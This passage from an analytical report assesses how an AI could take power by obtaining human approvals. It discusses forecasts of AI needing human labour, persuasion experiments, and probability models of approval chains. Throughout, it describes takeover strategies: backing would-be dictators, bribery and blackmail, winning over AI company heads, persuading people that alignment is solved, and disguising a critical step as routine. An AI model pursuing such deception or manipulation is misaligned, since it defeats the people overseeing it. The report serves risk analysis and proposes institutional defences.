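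People also keep some leverage for as long as the AI needs their labour. Clark's *Import AI 462* reports a debate about how long it will need it. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks that within ten years AI systems could run all the mines, factories and robots they need to keep growing, without human help. The journalist Timothy B. Lee sees less than a 10 per cent chance of this within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that AI could learn the missing skills through training and experiment.

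Until AI can manage without people, workers and soldiers have a kind of informal veto, because they can refuse to cooperate. An AI that took over before then would have to keep paying, deceiving or threatening them.

### Would a small advantage in persuasion be enough?

An AI too weak to win by force could look for people to win power on its behalf. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that this would take only a modest advantage over human persuaders, since Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon all gained control of countries with human abilities. An AI could back many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. Even if dictators owe their success to luck, the essay argues, an AI could, like Lenin, fail for years and then take advantage of a crisis.

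If an AI backed 100 people who each had a 1 per cent chance of taking over a country, and their chances were independent, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. In practice, the chances would not be independent, because two people in the same country would be competing for the same position, and one who was caught might expose the AI behind all the others.

The AI would also need less persuasion than the essay's title suggests. The people it backed would already want power, so its help would be an inducement. They would then have to overcome everyone who objected, and the historical dictators did this largely with threats and violence. Another online post, *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, calls bribery and blackmail the most effective forms of persuasion, because they get people to comply without changing their minds. This report classes bribery as inducement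 and blackmail as coercion. A dictator who came to power with an AI's help might get rid of it afterwards, as Tiberius got rid of Sejanus.

The essay's discussion of the heads of AI companies is more worrying. They tend to expect AI to turn out well, and almost a billion people talk to their models, which also write code that runs nearly everywhere. An AI that won over one of these company heads might not need a dictator's help. The company's employees could still refuse to help or could warn others, unless they were also deceived.

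One reader of the essay asked what such an AI would do with its power if it still couldn't run civilisation without people. Another answered that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the production of robots and take over once they were ready. In that plan, people approve the robots because the AI has persuaded them of something false.

### How persuasive AI is now

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a persuader. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

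| Human persuaders | How far they moved people, in points | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had good reasons to try hard. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

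The AI seems to have won mainly by giving people more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which were false. A minister could insist on short briefings and have someone check them, though checking takes time and requires people who can still do it.

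In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI instructed to persuade people to donate gave about 21p more than people who had discussed something neutral, while those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7p more. The AI in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment had no detectable effect, but it mostly went along with people's plans.

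When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on donations.

Whether this matters for a transfer of power depends on how people approve it. The effect has no time to fade if the minister can sign the order the same afternoon, but it would if parliament had to vote twice, six months apart. But an AI adviser could keep talking to members between the votes, and the experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

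Companies have released more capable models since these experiments, so the results may understate how persuasive AI is now. But participants were discussing public policy with strangers or deciding what to do with £1, and none had to give up an office or an army. An average shift of about 13 points would also leave someone who started at 20 out of 100 firmly opposed.

### Combining the steps

To see how much one difficult approval matters, suppose a takeover needs seven approvals. The probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real transfers of power.

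| Assumptions | Chance of getting everything the takeover needs |
|---|---|
| Seven independent approvals, each with a 90% chance | 48% |
| The same, but one approval has only a 20% chance | 11% |
| One approval has a 20% chance, and all seven move together | 20% |
| The AI can ask five independent people for the hard approval, and needs only one yes | 36% |
| The six easier approvals make the hard one unnecessary | 53% |

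If the approvals are independent, we multiply their probabilities. Seven approvals at 90 per cent each give a 48 per cent chance of getting them all (0.9⁷), and replacing one of them with a 20 per cent approval lowers that to 11 per cent (0.9⁶ × 0.2). If the easier approvals are always granted whenever the hard one is, the chance is 20 per cent. If the decisions are independent and the AI can ask five people for the hard approval, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Multiplying this by the 53 per cent chance of getting the other six gives 36 per cent.

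The most important assumption is that a refusal at the hard step stops the takeover. If the six easier approvals were certain, the AI's chance of success would rise only from 11 to 20 per cent. It would rise more if the AI could ask somebody else after a refusal, and more still if it no longer had to ask.

Persuasion and deception could both make the hard approval more likely. If persuasion raised the chance of that approval from 20 to 40 per cent, the overall chance of success would double to 21 per cent. If the AI disguised the hard step so that it looked as routine as the others, the chance of approval might rise to 90 per cent, and the overall chance would return to 48 per cent. In this example, successful deception helps the AI more than being able to ask five people.

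When decision-makers think alike, the effect depends on how many of them must approve what the AI wants. Similarity helps the AI if everyone must approve, as the 20 per cent figure shows. It hurts the AI if approval from any one of five people is enough, because five people who always agree give it no better chance than one. The chance of getting the hard approval then returns to 20 per cent, and the result falls back to 11 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions which share the same models may fail together. A government would therefore want its ministries to use different advisers when all of them must approve something. When any one ministry can approve it, a shared rule against giving approval would protect the government better.

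Asking five people is also risky for the AI. If it asks them one at a time, and each refusal has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a warning that ends the attempt, its chance of success falls from 36 to 23 per cent. If every refusal led to such a warning, the first refusal would end the attempt, and the chance of success would be 11 per cent. A government could make warnings more likely by keeping a record of rejected proposals and requiring every ministry to check it before approving a transfer of power.
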